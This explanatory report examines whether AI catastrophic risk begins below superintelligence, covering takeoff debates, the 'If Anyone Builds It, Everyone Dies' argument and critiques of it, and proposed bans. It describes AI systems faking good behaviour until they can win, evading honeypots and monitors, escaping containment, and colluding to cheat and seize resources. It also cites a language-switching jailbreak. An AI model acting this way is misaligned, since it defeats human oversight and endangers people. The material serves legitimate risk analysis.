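# Does AI catastrophic risk begin before superintelligence or only with it?

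## The question and the terms it depends on

Many researchers, and several of the companies that build AI, think that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse. They disagree about how capable an AI would have to be to cause one. Some tie the danger to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive tasks) and treat the harms of weaker systems as a separate and more manageable problem. Others expect the risk to rise well before then, through weapons, concentrated power or a slow loss of human influence. A few doubt that any such threshold exists.

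In one scenario for an AI catastrophe, a person with some training in biology wants to start a pandemic, and a language model supplies the steps that the person could not have worked out alone. The model answers questions but has no plan of its own, and it may be very bad at running a company or fighting a war. In another scenario, a superintelligence takes over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). In its last stage, as Katja Grace summarised it in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book, the AI carries out its plan openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition. A filter that blocks questions about viruses might prevent the pandemic but would not prevent the takeover.

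### From human level to superintelligence

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. The expert surveys that Bostrom reported instead asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This standard is lower in that the machine need only match a typical person, but higher in that "professions" include physical work such as surgery and plumbing. Some researchers told interviewers at the time that the notion of a human level was ill-defined.

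The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, so such a machine could design a better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion: accelerating progress that results when AI improves AI. Bostrom put the idea as a ratio:

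rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so the higher it is, the less intelligence each unit of effort adds. At first humans supply most of the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so optimization power grows as the AI does. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises just as fast, growth is only linear. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace set the argument out in ten steps and said she did not think it held. The step she found most controversial was the claim that rapid progress before crossover must either become explosive or bring crossover close.

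Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measured nearly the same interval but called days to months fast and years to decades slow. A three-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition but slow by theirs. Some people instead measure takeoff by the growth of the world economy, a test that the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about. The experts in Bostrom's surveys gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75% chance that it would within thirty. Bostrom thought a short gap was more likely than they did, and that progress would probably continue quickly past human level.

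Takeover scenarios usually depend on a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one actor to dominate all others combined. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on the rest of the world, since a technology sufficient to dominate everyone in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Similarly, an AI that could have overpowered the world of 2014 might fail against a world in which rival companies, armies and security teams run systems almost as good. There is therefore no fixed level of ability at which takeover becomes possible. Some disasters would not require this advantage. For example, an AI could destroy humanity and itself in the same attack without ever dominating the world.

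### Continuous does not mean slow

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. It is often confused with fast progress along a trend. Suppose a single number could measure AI capability. If that number doubled every month for a year, progress would be fast but have no discontinuity. If it instead grew at a rate of one doubling a year, but jumped tenfold one night in the sixth month, that jump would be a discontinuity.

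| Month | Smooth: doubles every month | Jump: doubles every year, with one tenfold leap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.4, then 14 |
| 9 | 512 | 17 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 20 |

In the smooth history, capability rises by a little over 2% every day without a jump, so anyone who plotted the first two months could have predicted the twelfth. Capability still ends about two hundred times higher than in the history with the jump. In that history, capability makes more than three years of progress at the old rate in one night, then returns to that rate.

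A claim that progress will be discontinuous means little until its author says whether the jump takes a day, a year or a century. Bostrom's plot of world output over the past ten thousand years looks like a flat line that suddenly turns straight up, but nobody living through the Industrial Revolution could have identified the day when the change happened.

A jump removes the intermediate systems on which people could have tested safeguards. It also removes the chance of a warning shot, a smaller failure that reveals a danger before a catastrophe occurs. Speed leaves the intermediate systems in place but gives people less time to learn from them. If inspectors need six months to study a system and write rules for it, capability in the smooth history multiplies by 64 in that time. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare the interval at which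 consequential changes reach users with the time an adequate response takes. They caution that a slow response does not prove that people are unprotected, because existing restrictions may cover the new behaviour.

### How bad, and for how long

People who seem to disagree about when AI risk begins sometimes have different harms in mind. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a vast scale, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could recover. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk could begin with a model that can help make a pathogen, even if extinction requires a superintelligence.

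Authors define "catastrophic" differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, and still allow recovery; it cites the Black Death and the influenza of 1918. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies it to risks of several million deaths or of severe disruption to the global order. Chin also counts existential risk as a kind of catastrophic risk, whereas Grey and Segerie separate the two by whether humanity can recover. A published probability of "AI catastrophe" could use any of these meanings.

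Sienicki and Sienicki split the existential category into three outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never rebuild, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on in comfort but have lost for good any real influence over where civilisation goes. They then separate the routes to these outcomes with a piece of bookkeeping:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

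Here Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes once a catastrophe has happened. They give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% and Q is 98%, because people are spread across the globe and have come through terrible disasters before. The first term is then 2% of 20%, or 0.4%. If there is also a 3% chance that humanity loses control gradually, with no disaster along the way, the total is 3.4%, and almost all of it comes from gradual loss of control. A person with these figures would worry about near-term weapons and about human extinction for different reasons, and would not expect the first to lead to the second. Anyone who does expect that would have to explain why humanity would fail to survive and rebuild.

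### Three shapes of risk

Imagine a graph with AI capability along the bottom and risk up the side. The competing positions amount to different curves.

The curve may be a step, with risk close to zero while humanity as a whole can still defeat the AI and very high once it cannot. On this view, we learn rather little from the failures of weak systems, because they cannot win and we don't see what they would do if they could. People who hold this view often add that humanity gets only one attempt at building a superintelligence safely, because a failed attempt would leave nobody to make another.

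Risk may instead rise steadily with general ability. People give more capable systems more consequential work and check them less, and mistakes or abuses do more harm. If so, warning shots should be common and should grow worse roughly in proportion to what the systems can do.

Risk may instead rise in steps, with a separate threshold below superintelligence for each danger, such as serious help with a biological weapon, attacks on power grids, or the automation of AI research. Many safety policies assume something like this. They use "capability threshold" to mean the level of a specific dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. For biology, the relevant quantity is uplift, which is how much an AI improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already had. Researchers measure it in controlled trials.

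Sienicki and Sienicki give a reason to expect separate thresholds for human misuse of AI and for harm by an AI acting on its own. They list four ingredients for misuse: the AI's capability, its access to the outside world, the severity of the harmful use and the weakness of safeguards. For an AI acting on its own, they add autonomy, persistence and strategic competence, and replace the human's bad goals with the AI's departure from its intended ones. Since misuse requires less of the AI, it can plausibly become dangerous sooner. The scheme isn't based on measurements, so it cannot show where any of the thresholds lie.

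Risk can jump even when capability grows smoothly, just as a river that rises one centimetre an hour tops the levee at a particular moment. In the smooth history above, if the dangerous level were 1,000, AI would cross it near the end of the tenth month, having stood at about half that level a month earlier. The step in risk need not be perfectly sharp. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate this with an S-shaped formula, 1/(1 + e^−u), in which u combines the conditions that matter for a given danger. As u goes from −3 to 3, the result climbs continuously from about 0.05 to about 0.95, which would look like a threshold to someone who saw only the two ends.

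The shapes can also combine, since a series of recoverable dangers could lead up to a sudden and much larger one. Grey and Segerie describe one world with a long period of catastrophic risk and another in which severe existential risk emerges suddenly, and they leave open which of the two the pace of takeoff will produce. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes the related view that some of the hardest challenges will arrive before there is a superintelligence both able and inclined to help with them.

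### Why uneven abilities blur the threshold

All three curves put capability on a single axis, but real systems don't fit on one because an AI can be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. People in the field often call this jaggedness. The observation is old, and Bostrom quotes a version of it from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who was struck that AI had mastered most of what requires "thinking" but little of what people and animals do without thinking.

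Forecasts have misjudged both when AI would gain an ability and which other abilities would come with it. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that programs might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players alive, in 2016. He also reported a common opinion that an AI with an adult's command of language would be at most a very short step from doing everything else that human intelligence can do. Language models have since learned to read and write about as well as an educated adult, but for years afterwards they made mistakes on tasks most adults find easy.

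An invented example shows the problem with using a single threshold. Suppose a skilled human scores 1 on every ability, while an AI scores 5 in mathematics, 3 in programming, 0.6 in long-range planning and 0.2 in guiding laboratory work. The AI's average is 2.2, more than twice the human level, but its lowest score is only a fifth of that level. A danger that requires only programming is already present in this example, while one that requires all four abilities may be years away. If developers wait for the lowest score to reach 1 before they announce human-level AI, the other three scores may be far above 1 by then, so the AI they announce would already be superhuman in most respects.

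An AI may not need the full set, either. Bostrom thought that strength in only a few narrow areas might be enough, in the very long run, to take over much of the reachable universe. But he was describing a patient, unified actor with no opponents, and an AI that tried this on Earth would face billions of them. Dangers short of takeover require even less capability. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

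As of December 2026, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but it fails at many research tasks that a person could do in an afternoon. No released system is far better than the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks, though the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models.

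### Three questions for any scenario

We can place a scenario in this dispute by asking three questions. How capable must the AI be, and in which abilities? Does the scenario require a sudden jump in AI capabilities, or would steady progress lead to it just as well? How bad would the outcome be, and could humanity reverse it?

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Bostrom recounts, is a small test case. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund started a program to sell futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and passed them quickly among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. The programs involved almost no AI. Bostrom calls them neither particularly intelligent nor sophisticated, and considers the threat fundamentally different from that of superintelligence. The crash came from an interaction that nobody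 had foreseen, not from a jump in ability. At the worst moment, the market had lost about a trillion dollars in value. Almost all of it was recoverable, because an automatic rule halted trading in the contracts for five seconds at 2:45, prices soon began to rise again, and the exchanges agreed that evening to cancel the most absurd trades.

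## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the argument from a single attempt

The best-known recent argument that catastrophic risk begins suddenly, with superintelligence, is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to build a superintelligence. He soon came to think that this would be a disaster, as Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* (2025), her critical review of the book in *Asterisk*.

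Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they write that nobody knows when such an AI will be developed, and that quite possibly nobody will know until it is too late for governments to act. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's researchers write that they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

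### From goals nobody chose to a single attempt

The forecaster Peter Wildeford has broken the book's argument into steps. Max Harms, who researches alignment (giving an AI goals that its makers would endorse), reproduces them in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review. The argument starts from the claim that machines will eventually surpass people at everything, because they have advantages in speed and memory and human ability is not a natural stopping point. Chess and Go programs, for example, passed the best human players and kept improving.

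Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems are grown rather than crafted. Developers start with a vast array of numbers, called weights, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts them towards whatever scores better on the training tasks, instead of writing the AI's behaviour line by line. They can check that the resulting system performs well, but they cannot reliably identify its goals by inspecting the weights or edit the weights to give it different goals.

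*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training an AI for general competence gives it goals as a side effect, and that many different goals would have earned the same scores in training. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever customers approve of its answers. The AI might come to pursue what is good for customers, their approval, or something stranger that happened to go along with approval in training. These goals would lead to different actions once the AI had options it lacked before. More intelligence wouldn't solve this, since an AI could understand exactly what its developers wanted and still pursue something else.

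Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off. An AI with strange goals would therefore have a reason to remove humanity even if it bore us no ill will. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be no more likely to create a future full of flourishing people than we are to make sure our houses contain a prime number of stones. They also answer several objections, such as the suggestion that humans might be useful to the AI as workers, trading partners or pets.

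The last premise, that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning an AI able to defeat it, makes the risk curve a step rather than a gradual rise. Harms compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. We have spacecraft and know a good deal about flying them, but we get only one chance to deflect the asteroid. The book's own comparisons include space probes, which engineers cannot repair after launch, and computer security, where an opponent needs to find only one flaw.

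Some of these premises are weaker than others. Collier, who does worry about superintelligence, disputes the inference that AIs will be "alien" because they are "grown". Today's leading systems learn from text that people wrote, and when they have misbehaved, their motives have been easy to understand. Chatbots, for example, flatter users because flattery keeps users coming back and makes money for the company. She adds that Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AIs would have alien values, when he assumed that programmers would write them by hand. If he reached the same conclusion under the opposite assumption, it cannot depend much on how developers now build AI.

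### Why a weak AI might behave well

An AI with bad goals might not show them while it was weak. Harms notes that an AI with no realistic chance of taking over might avoid even thinking about it, because such thoughts would gain it nothing. He calls it an open question whether the first dangerous AI will differ from its predecessors in this way.

An AI's behaviour could change even if its goals stay the same. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 40, and a failed takeover at 0 because people would shut it down. It does best by cooperating while its chance of success is below 40% and attempting a takeover once the chance is higher. If that chance starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, observers see more than three years of good behaviour before the AI tries to seize power.

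The example also shows when we should expect early failures. An AI that expects its developers to retrain it next week gains little from cooperating. If it values cooperation at only 5, it should try to escape once its chance of success passes 5%, and at those odds it will usually fail. An AI that overrates its abilities would also act too soon. The long quiet period depends on AIs being patient and judging their odds well.

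Such an AI would weaken the evidence that safety tests provide. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that an AI is aligned and that it is misaligned but waiting. An aligned AI passes every test, and a waiting one passes each test with probability q. After n passes in a row:

odds that the AI is misaligned = qⁿ to 1

If a misaligned AI has a 99% chance of passing each test, a hundred passes lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%, and five hundred lower it to below 1%. If a misaligned AI is certain to pass, because it misbehaves only when it can win and no test gives it that chance, a million passes leave the probability at 50%. Real tests are less informative than this calculation implies, since many resemble one another and an AI that passes one will tend to pass the rest.

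Researchers can try to lower q with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to escape or cheat. Honeypots work only while the AI believes they are real, and training an AI out of the bad behaviour they expose may also teach it to recognise them. Researchers can also read the AI's reasoning, but this helps only if the reasoning is legible and honest. How much we can learn from a weak AI's good behaviour therefore depends on what the AI can detect and conceal, both of which researchers can study in today's systems.

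### The story of Sable

The middle of the book tells a story about how humanity might lose. It is meant as an example, not a forecast, as Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. A company called Galvanic has an AI called Sable, which improves on earlier models in three ways. Two of these are parallel scaling, which lets it apply much more computing power to a problem at once, and reasoning mostly in long lists of numbers instead of English. Galvanic therefore relies on other AIs to translate a little of this reasoning, imperfectly, into words.

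One night the engineers set Sable to think for sixteen hours about a large set of mathematics problems. Sable concludes that new skills would help, that it can steer the changes to its own weights to acquire them, and that it can get round its training against leaving the data centre. As it keeps thinking about how to think, its thoughts turn into something like a new language. Galvanic's alarms, which were trained to detect certain kinds of thought, miss those thoughts in this unfamiliar form. Sable escapes and carries out a months-long plan that depends heavily on biological manufacturing and includes a pandemic in several waves. Tiny molecular machines as strong as diamond come later.

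Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose AIs that "can't self-improve much", and that cannot reach vast superintelligence until well after humanity has lost power, to show that their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The book's text partly supports him. Sable does improve itself before it escapes, acquiring skills and a better way of thinking in a single night, which is more than any AI in the story had managed before. But neither Harms nor the people who argued with him about the book quote any passage in which Sable redesigns itself repeatedly before the takeover, and none of the passages they do quote shows how much it improves that night.

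*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does seem to treat Sable as superhuman. It says the story could instead have been about "thousands of superhuman machine intelligences", all waiting for the day when a change of strategy would succeed. AI in Context, which made a video version, says in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and their retelling that Sable has several abilities that the most powerful current models lack but could plausibly gain within a few years. Sable must be better than people at hacking, planning and biology, or at least good enough at all of them and able to run in many copies. It need not greatly exceed the best humans at practically everything. If Harms is right about the later chapters, the book's catastrophe begins somewhere below the superintelligence its title suggests, and the "It" in the title means any misaligned AI that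 can win.

### Collier's objection and Harms's reply

Collier argues in her review that the single-attempt argument rests on a hidden assumption that today's AIs are so unlike the dangerous one that studying them teaches us nothing. She thinks we get more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. She points out that AI has improved along fairly regular trends as developers used more computing power. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky have argued about this prediction at length. Yudkowsky told Collier that his case does not depend on a fast takeoff, but she does not accept this.

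Harms replies that the premises about alien goals and the usefulness of power hold at any speed. He adds that a continuous trend can lead to an intelligence explosion, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which forecasters extended existing trends until AI began to improve itself. As for the single attempt, he grants that a long period with weaker systems would teach us a lot. A weaker AI that tries to take over and fails may yield useful information, but it doesn't give anyone experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

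Clara Collier replied in the comments on Harms's post. She withdrew her claim that the book needs an intelligence explosion, saying she had chosen the most extreme wording possible. She still thought the story needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier systems, because Sable gains both the ability and the desire to escape in one night. She also questioned whether a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily be able to take over the world. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in such stories would take many rounds of slow physical experiments, however clever the designer. She thought there is a wide range of capability levels at which AI exceeds human experts but cannot defeat humanity alone, and that the outcome in that range depends on how people and their own AIs respond.

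Another commenter thought she had exaggerated the jump. In the book, AI models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024, and Galvanic's engineers had designed Sable to reason in numbers. The commenter thought three advances in one generation was rather a lot, but consistent with recent large training runs. A third participant agreed that the story contains a jump, since Sable's new way of thinking suddenly makes it more capable and also breaks the monitoring. But this participant thought the story didn't need the gain in capability, because an ordinary update might have scrambled Sable's reasoning enough that the monitors couldn't read it, without making Sable smarter.

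### Smooth progress with an abrupt outcome

A takeover either succeeds or fails, however smoothly capability grows, just as a levee either holds or fails as the river rises. A standard formula from the economics of contests shows how abrupt the change can be. In this formula, s is the AI's strength divided by the combined strength of everyone resisting it, and k measures how decisive a small advantage is.

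chance that a takeover succeeds = sᵏ / (1 + sᵏ)

| AI's relative strength (s) | Small advantages matter little (k = 1) | Small advantages are decisive (k = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 56% | 86% |
| 2 | 67% | 99.6% |

The numbers are only illustrative. If relative strength doubles every year, it goes from 0.8 to 1.25 in under eight months, and the AI's chance of winning in the right-hand column rises from 14% to 86% without a jump in capability. Harms is therefore correct that the single attempt does not require a discontinuity.

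Collier's point about biology still holds, because it concerns s, the AI's relative strength. If experiments take years and the defenders have good AI of their own, an AI could be far better than any human expert and still have a relative strength well below 1. That would delay the danger, and defenders who kept improving might postpone it indefinitely. But in the left-hand column, where small advantages matter little, weak AIs also have a real chance of winning. An AI at half the strength of its opponents wins one attempt in three, so humanity would be unlikely to survive several attempts.

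Smooth progress does help researchers learn, because the last AI that couldn't defeat humanity and the first one that could would be built by similar methods a few months apart. Most of what researchers know about the weaker AI should apply to the stronger one, including which monitoring tools work on it. But the weaker AI's behavior may not predict the stronger one's if the weaker AI was holding back until it had a better chance of winning.

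This makes the book's near-certainty hard to defend. Collier says she would agree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. Harms agreed in the comments that the book had not shown extinction to be certain, since nobody knows how good alignment research will be when the first superintelligence appears. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to take over the world.

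### What the failures of weaker systems teach

Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence from weaker systems mainly to show that safeguards break in unexpected ways. In 2022, companies trained language models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users were still getting round this by asking in Portuguese. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that it is easier to stop an AI from displaying a skill than to remove the skill. They think that a sufficiently capable AI will eventually get past any set of "clever tricks". They also doubt that a company that noticed the problem would gain much by stopping, because a less careful competitor would carry on.

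Collier draws a different lesson from the same record. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, produced a jealous tirade against a journalist, and developers have since made such outbursts very rare. She attributes many other failures to companies' incentives or haste rather than to the difficulty of the problem. She thinks companies could solve reward hacking, in which an AI satisfies the letter of a test while defeating its purpose, but have not made it a priority. This doesn't make her confident, since companies might be just as careless with an AI that could do far more damage. But rules or public pressure might correct that carelessness, unlike a technical barrier that nobody could get past.

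People can learn from failures only if the failures happen early enough and people notice and understand them. Events in the summer of 2026 tested whether these conditions hold. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026), a retrospective on the book, describes how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI disclosed the matter only at the end of July, and outsiders did not learn how serious it had been until August. Groups of agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire computing resources.

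*Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), an interview with one of the outside investigators, ran under the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) found the explanation for the "swarms" relatively mundane and said such alarms concern one specific type of AI system. Both could be correct, since a mundane mechanism can still do harm when a more capable system uses it. The incident counts against the idea that AIs will behave perfectly until they can win, because these agents misbehaved while people could still stop them. But the months of delay also show that a warning can appear and pass inside a company before anyone outside hears of it.

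The company Mechanize makes a more basic objection in an essay that a LessWrong user reposted with comments as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. Mechanize regards the book as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, and calls that case unfalsifiable. This objection has some force if an AI's good behaviour is treated as concealment and its bad behaviour as proof of the danger. It has less force against the narrower claims on which the argument depends. The case for doom would be weaker if capable AIs consistently declined convincing fake opportunities to seize power, or if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its weights and found the intended ones.

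### Irving's coin flip

Geoffrey Irving reaches a similar conclusion with less certainty. Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, an essay in TIME, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and wrote that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. The figure is a rough one that reflects several basic disputes about AI, which experts have not settled and which Irving does not expect them to settle while there is still time to change course.

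Irving thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone, which *Media Monitor* (2026) lists in a summary of the essay:

- hacking, to take over computers and move between them
- persuasion, to get people to act on its behalf
- concealing its thoughts from humans, which Irving says is increasingly common in the newest models
- planning and coordination among agents, to multiply what they can do

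Biology and robotics are missing from the list, presumably because an AI with the four listed skills could get people and hacked machines to do the physical work. Irving also considers these four skills very close to what AI companies deliberately train for. A company that wants an AI to find security flaws and manage a team of software agents is already developing two of them.

The list doesn't specify how much of each ability would be enough. Current models have some of all four, and humanity has survived so far. Irving writes about superintelligent AI, but an AI could be superhuman at these four things and mediocre at much else, which would put the danger below superintelligence as this report uses the word. Many human-level systems acting together might also have enough of all four, which a later section discusses.

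Irving does expect one change in kind, a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, the notes to a podcast interview. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. Afterwards, models will increasingly supply the feedback that developers use to train the next models. This threshold depends on whether people can check the AI's work, while the book's depends on whether the AI could win a fight. If Irving's threshold comes first, as it could, researchers would lose their ability to recognise failures before a takeover became possible, and the later warnings would be the hardest to interpret.

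### Stopping before the threshold

If a failed attempt is fatal and nobody knows where the threshold lies, it makes sense to stop well short of it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate and verifiable worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, with treaties, monitored stocks of computer chips and a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips cost over $200,000, so the limit would affect few private individuals, but the largest training runs at the time of the book used tens of thousands of chips. They would exempt medical AI under suitable oversight. They say governments could at least prepare to halt development later, though they consider this first step insufficient.

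Collier says that governments could not implement the chip rule and that it would crash the world economy if they did. Harms doesn't see how it would crash the economy, since existing AI tools would stay in use and people would give up only gains they don't yet have. Neither estimates those gains, which could be large. Irving also calls for a pause now, and said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough to slow development, though it would be hard to get.

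In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would turn some of this into law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, without which a national ban would not address the book's central worry.

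The sponsors define superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This report calls that human-level AI, which is a much lower threshold than superintelligence. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but it would be difficult to enforce. An inspector could confirm that an AI had this ability only by watching it disempower humanity, or by trusting tests that a patient AI might deliberately fail. The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that the superintelligence would not prevent it.

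To work, a ban has to apply earlier, so the bill also covers AI with certain "precursor" traits. The sponsors' summary does not list these traits, but it names subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks as dangerous capabilities whose removal the agency would supervise. Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Someone who accepts the single-attempt argument would see that as a reason to act quickly, while someone who expects many recoverable failures first would see the ban as outlawing useful systems because of what their successors might do. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Joey Cappelletti of the Associated Press (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged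 it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

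## The dispute over takeoff speeds between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Collier and Harms were continuing an old argument. Yudkowsky has been debating since 2008 whether AI will arrive with a sudden jump. His opponent then was the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he shared a blog. In 2018, Paul Christiano argued that the change would be gradual and proposed a test for this.

### Hanson's case against a sudden takeoff

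In 2008 Yudkowsky expected an AI to reach a point where it could keep improving itself, and then to gain ability rapidly. He called this "FOOM". Hanson calls it a local explosion, because one project leaves the rest of the world behind. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's later description, in which a single AI and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and then find one big innovation in the AI's architecture.

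Hanson estimated that the AI would need about sixty doublings in roughly a week, or about one every three hours, to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. He granted that two things can speed each other up, and that in theory such a loop can run to infinity. But he argued that in a real economy dozens of factors grow together, many with diminishing returns, and the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate, with rare shifts to a faster one. A loop strong enough to overcome this pattern would be very unusual.

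Hanson also doubted that a lone team could stay ahead. At a public debate in 2011, he pointed out that a programming language with many users improves faster than one with few, because more people contribute to it. A team working alone in a basement would need a huge advantage to make up for losing those contributions. Yudkowsky had argued that human thinking is full of visible flaws, so an AI could pass us just by correcting them. Hanson answered that a person can see a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

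Yudkowsky rejected the figure of a week. He imagined that reaching the critical point would take some years of work, and said a two-year takeoff would serve his argument just as well. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of.

Hanson did concede one kind of threshold. If engineers could scan a human brain and run it as software, an almost correct copy would be useless, but a correct one would work as well as a person. If computing were cheap by then, whoever succeeded first could run a great many copies. He thought this unlikely because computing would probably still be expensive. Yudkowsky believed that intelligence in general has such a threshold, and compared it to a phone number: dialling 90% of the digits correctly does not connect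 you to the person.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a web page that indexes the debate, lists further exchanges between Hanson and Yudkowsky from 2014 and 2017. Events since then have supported Yudkowsky's view on generality, because a single language model now does work that Hanson expected many specialised systems to do. Hanson was closer to right about the spread of ideas, since several companies have models of similar strength and no small, isolated team has pulled far ahead of them.

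### Christiano's test

Christiano published *Takeoff Speeds* in February 2018. He expected a few years to pass between AI that visibly transforms the world and AI that is incredibly powerful. He called this a slow takeoff, though it would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one.

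If output doubles in T years, the average annual growth rate g is:

g = 2^(1/T) − 1

| Time for world output to double | Average annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly today's pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano predicts that the world economy will go through a period of growing by about 19% a year, several times faster than today, before it first doubles in a single year.

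Economic growth has sped up enormously before, though both speeds look implausible compared with recent decades. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists the doublings of world output since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, the next 600, then 200 and 100, and by the mid-twentieth century a doubling took about 20. The acceleration then stopped, and the latest doublings have taken 20 years or more.

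Christiano at first thought that a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it would be more abrupt than anything in the historical record. Kokotajlo looked for precedents on behalf of the research group AI Impacts and found two, both from around the time of the agricultural revolution. Christiano accepted the correction but remained sceptical of the numbers. His scepticism was reasonable, because estimates of output that far back are mostly guesses about population, multiplied by an assumed constant output per person.

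### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

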